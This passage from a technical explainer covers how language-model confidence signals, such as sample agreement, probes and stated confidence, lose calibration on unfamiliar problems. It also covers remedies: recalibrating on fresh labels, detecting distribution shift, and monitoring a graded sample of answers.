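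Using sample agreement as a measure of confidence assumes that wrong answers will differ from one another, but an unfamiliar problem can trigger the same misconception in every sample. In the financial study, agreement stayed fairly well calibrated on average, with an error of 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for the generative model's probability. But on both news and tweets, the pattern reversed at the highest level of agreement, where the model could be consistently wrong.

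Probes rely on activations separating success from failure in the same way on new problems. This can fail badly, as it did when the trivia probes fell to near chance on school mathematics. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested a change of wording by training a probe on French questions and applying it to questions in other languages. Discrimination declined as the languages became more distant from French. Calibration instead depended more on the model's accuracy in each language, as the formula for $p'$ would suggest.

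Stated confidence is a reliable signal only if it falls as fast as accuracy, and R1-Distill's did not. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does, which produces overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people.

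Even after RLCR training, which teaches reasoning models to state accurate confidence, the model that Wang and colleagues examined was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on the harder AIME 2026. Teaching the model to use the full range of confidence levels before RLCR reduced both errors. On LiveBench reasoning problems, which were not in the training data, the added step cut the calibration error from 29.1% to 7.8%.

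*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Training on mathematics also improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where accuracy is very low, a competing method had lower calibration error, but CALIBER discriminated better between right and wrong answers. Uniformly low confidence is well calibrated on such questions, but, like Model A's, it doesn't show which answers are right.

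Trained refusals can weaken in the same way, as when CaRL's selective risk rose from 3% on Countdown to 27% on Sudoku.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to grade some answers to the new problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. Fifty examples can be enough to correct an overall bias, but they are too few for a strict guarantee. Even if all 50 answers pass the threshold and are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on selective risk is 5.8%.

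Saeed and colleagues set a separate threshold for each new task after further training, by grading 160 answers per task. This worked well for customer requests that might fall outside the listed categories, where the larger model answered 67% of the requests and got 3.5% of those wrong. On financial news topics, the same model answered 22 of 300 questions and got 6 wrong, an error rate of 27% against a target of 10%.

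Restoring a guarantee usually lowers coverage. In the opening example, suppose the developer can tell easy problems from hard ones but can't rank the hard ones any further. Of every 100 answers that pass the old threshold, 20 are now to easy problems and 80 to hard ones. To bring the risk back to 5%, the system can keep all 20 answers to easy problems but only 5 of the answers to hard ones, so it withholds 75 of the 100.

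*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect on customer requests, some of which fit none of the listed categories. When these made up 30% of requests, compared with about 6% in the evaluation data, the old rule's precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, with 45.5% coverage. A conditional shift was worse because the inputs looked the same as before, so there was nothing to reweight. At 5% severity, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated rule abstained on every request.

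A developer can also prepare for change by setting thresholds on several kinds of problem and using the strictest. Saeed and colleagues took one threshold from the original tasks and another from two stand-in tasks. Using the stricter one everywhere reduced the number of tests above the 10% target from 6 to 2 for the larger model and from 4 to 3 for the smaller, but it lowered the larger model's coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

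### Detecting unfamiliar problems

A program can compare a model's activations on a new problem with those on familiar problems and raise an alarm if they are far apart. In the *SHIFT-JEV* experiments, this method detected new topics in at least 97% of simulated streams, after about 12 questions. But the same distance hardly predicted which answers were wrong, with a discrimination of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some familiar-looking questions are hard, and Kamath and colleagues had already warned that rejecting everything unfamiliar is too cautious, because models answer many such questions correctly.

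Detectors based on confidence or activations can also miss a change. When the only change was how often each option was correct, they detected it in at most 1% of streams, because each question still looked normal. Counting how often the model chose each option detected the change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 questions. This works when every question has the same short list of options. Open-ended research problems have no such list, so a developer would have to track something else, such as the mix of topics.

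An alarm helps only if the system has a safer way to respond. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold. On MMLU, the share of streams that exceeded the risk target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. After the switch, the smaller model answered fewer of the requests that might fall outside the listed categories, but its answers were no safer.

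### Monitoring a sample of answers

Grading a random sample of accepted answers measures the risk directly and works for any kind of change. Suppose graders check 60 answers and raise an alarm if at least 7 are wrong. If the risk is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the risk has risen to 14%, the graders detect the rise about 75% of the time.

Smaller changes take far more grading to detect. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases. Users also receive wrong answers before the alarm. If graders check one accepted answer in a hundred, users have received 6,000 answers by the time 60 have been graded. At a risk of 14%, about 840 of those answers are wrong, compared with 300 at the original 5%.
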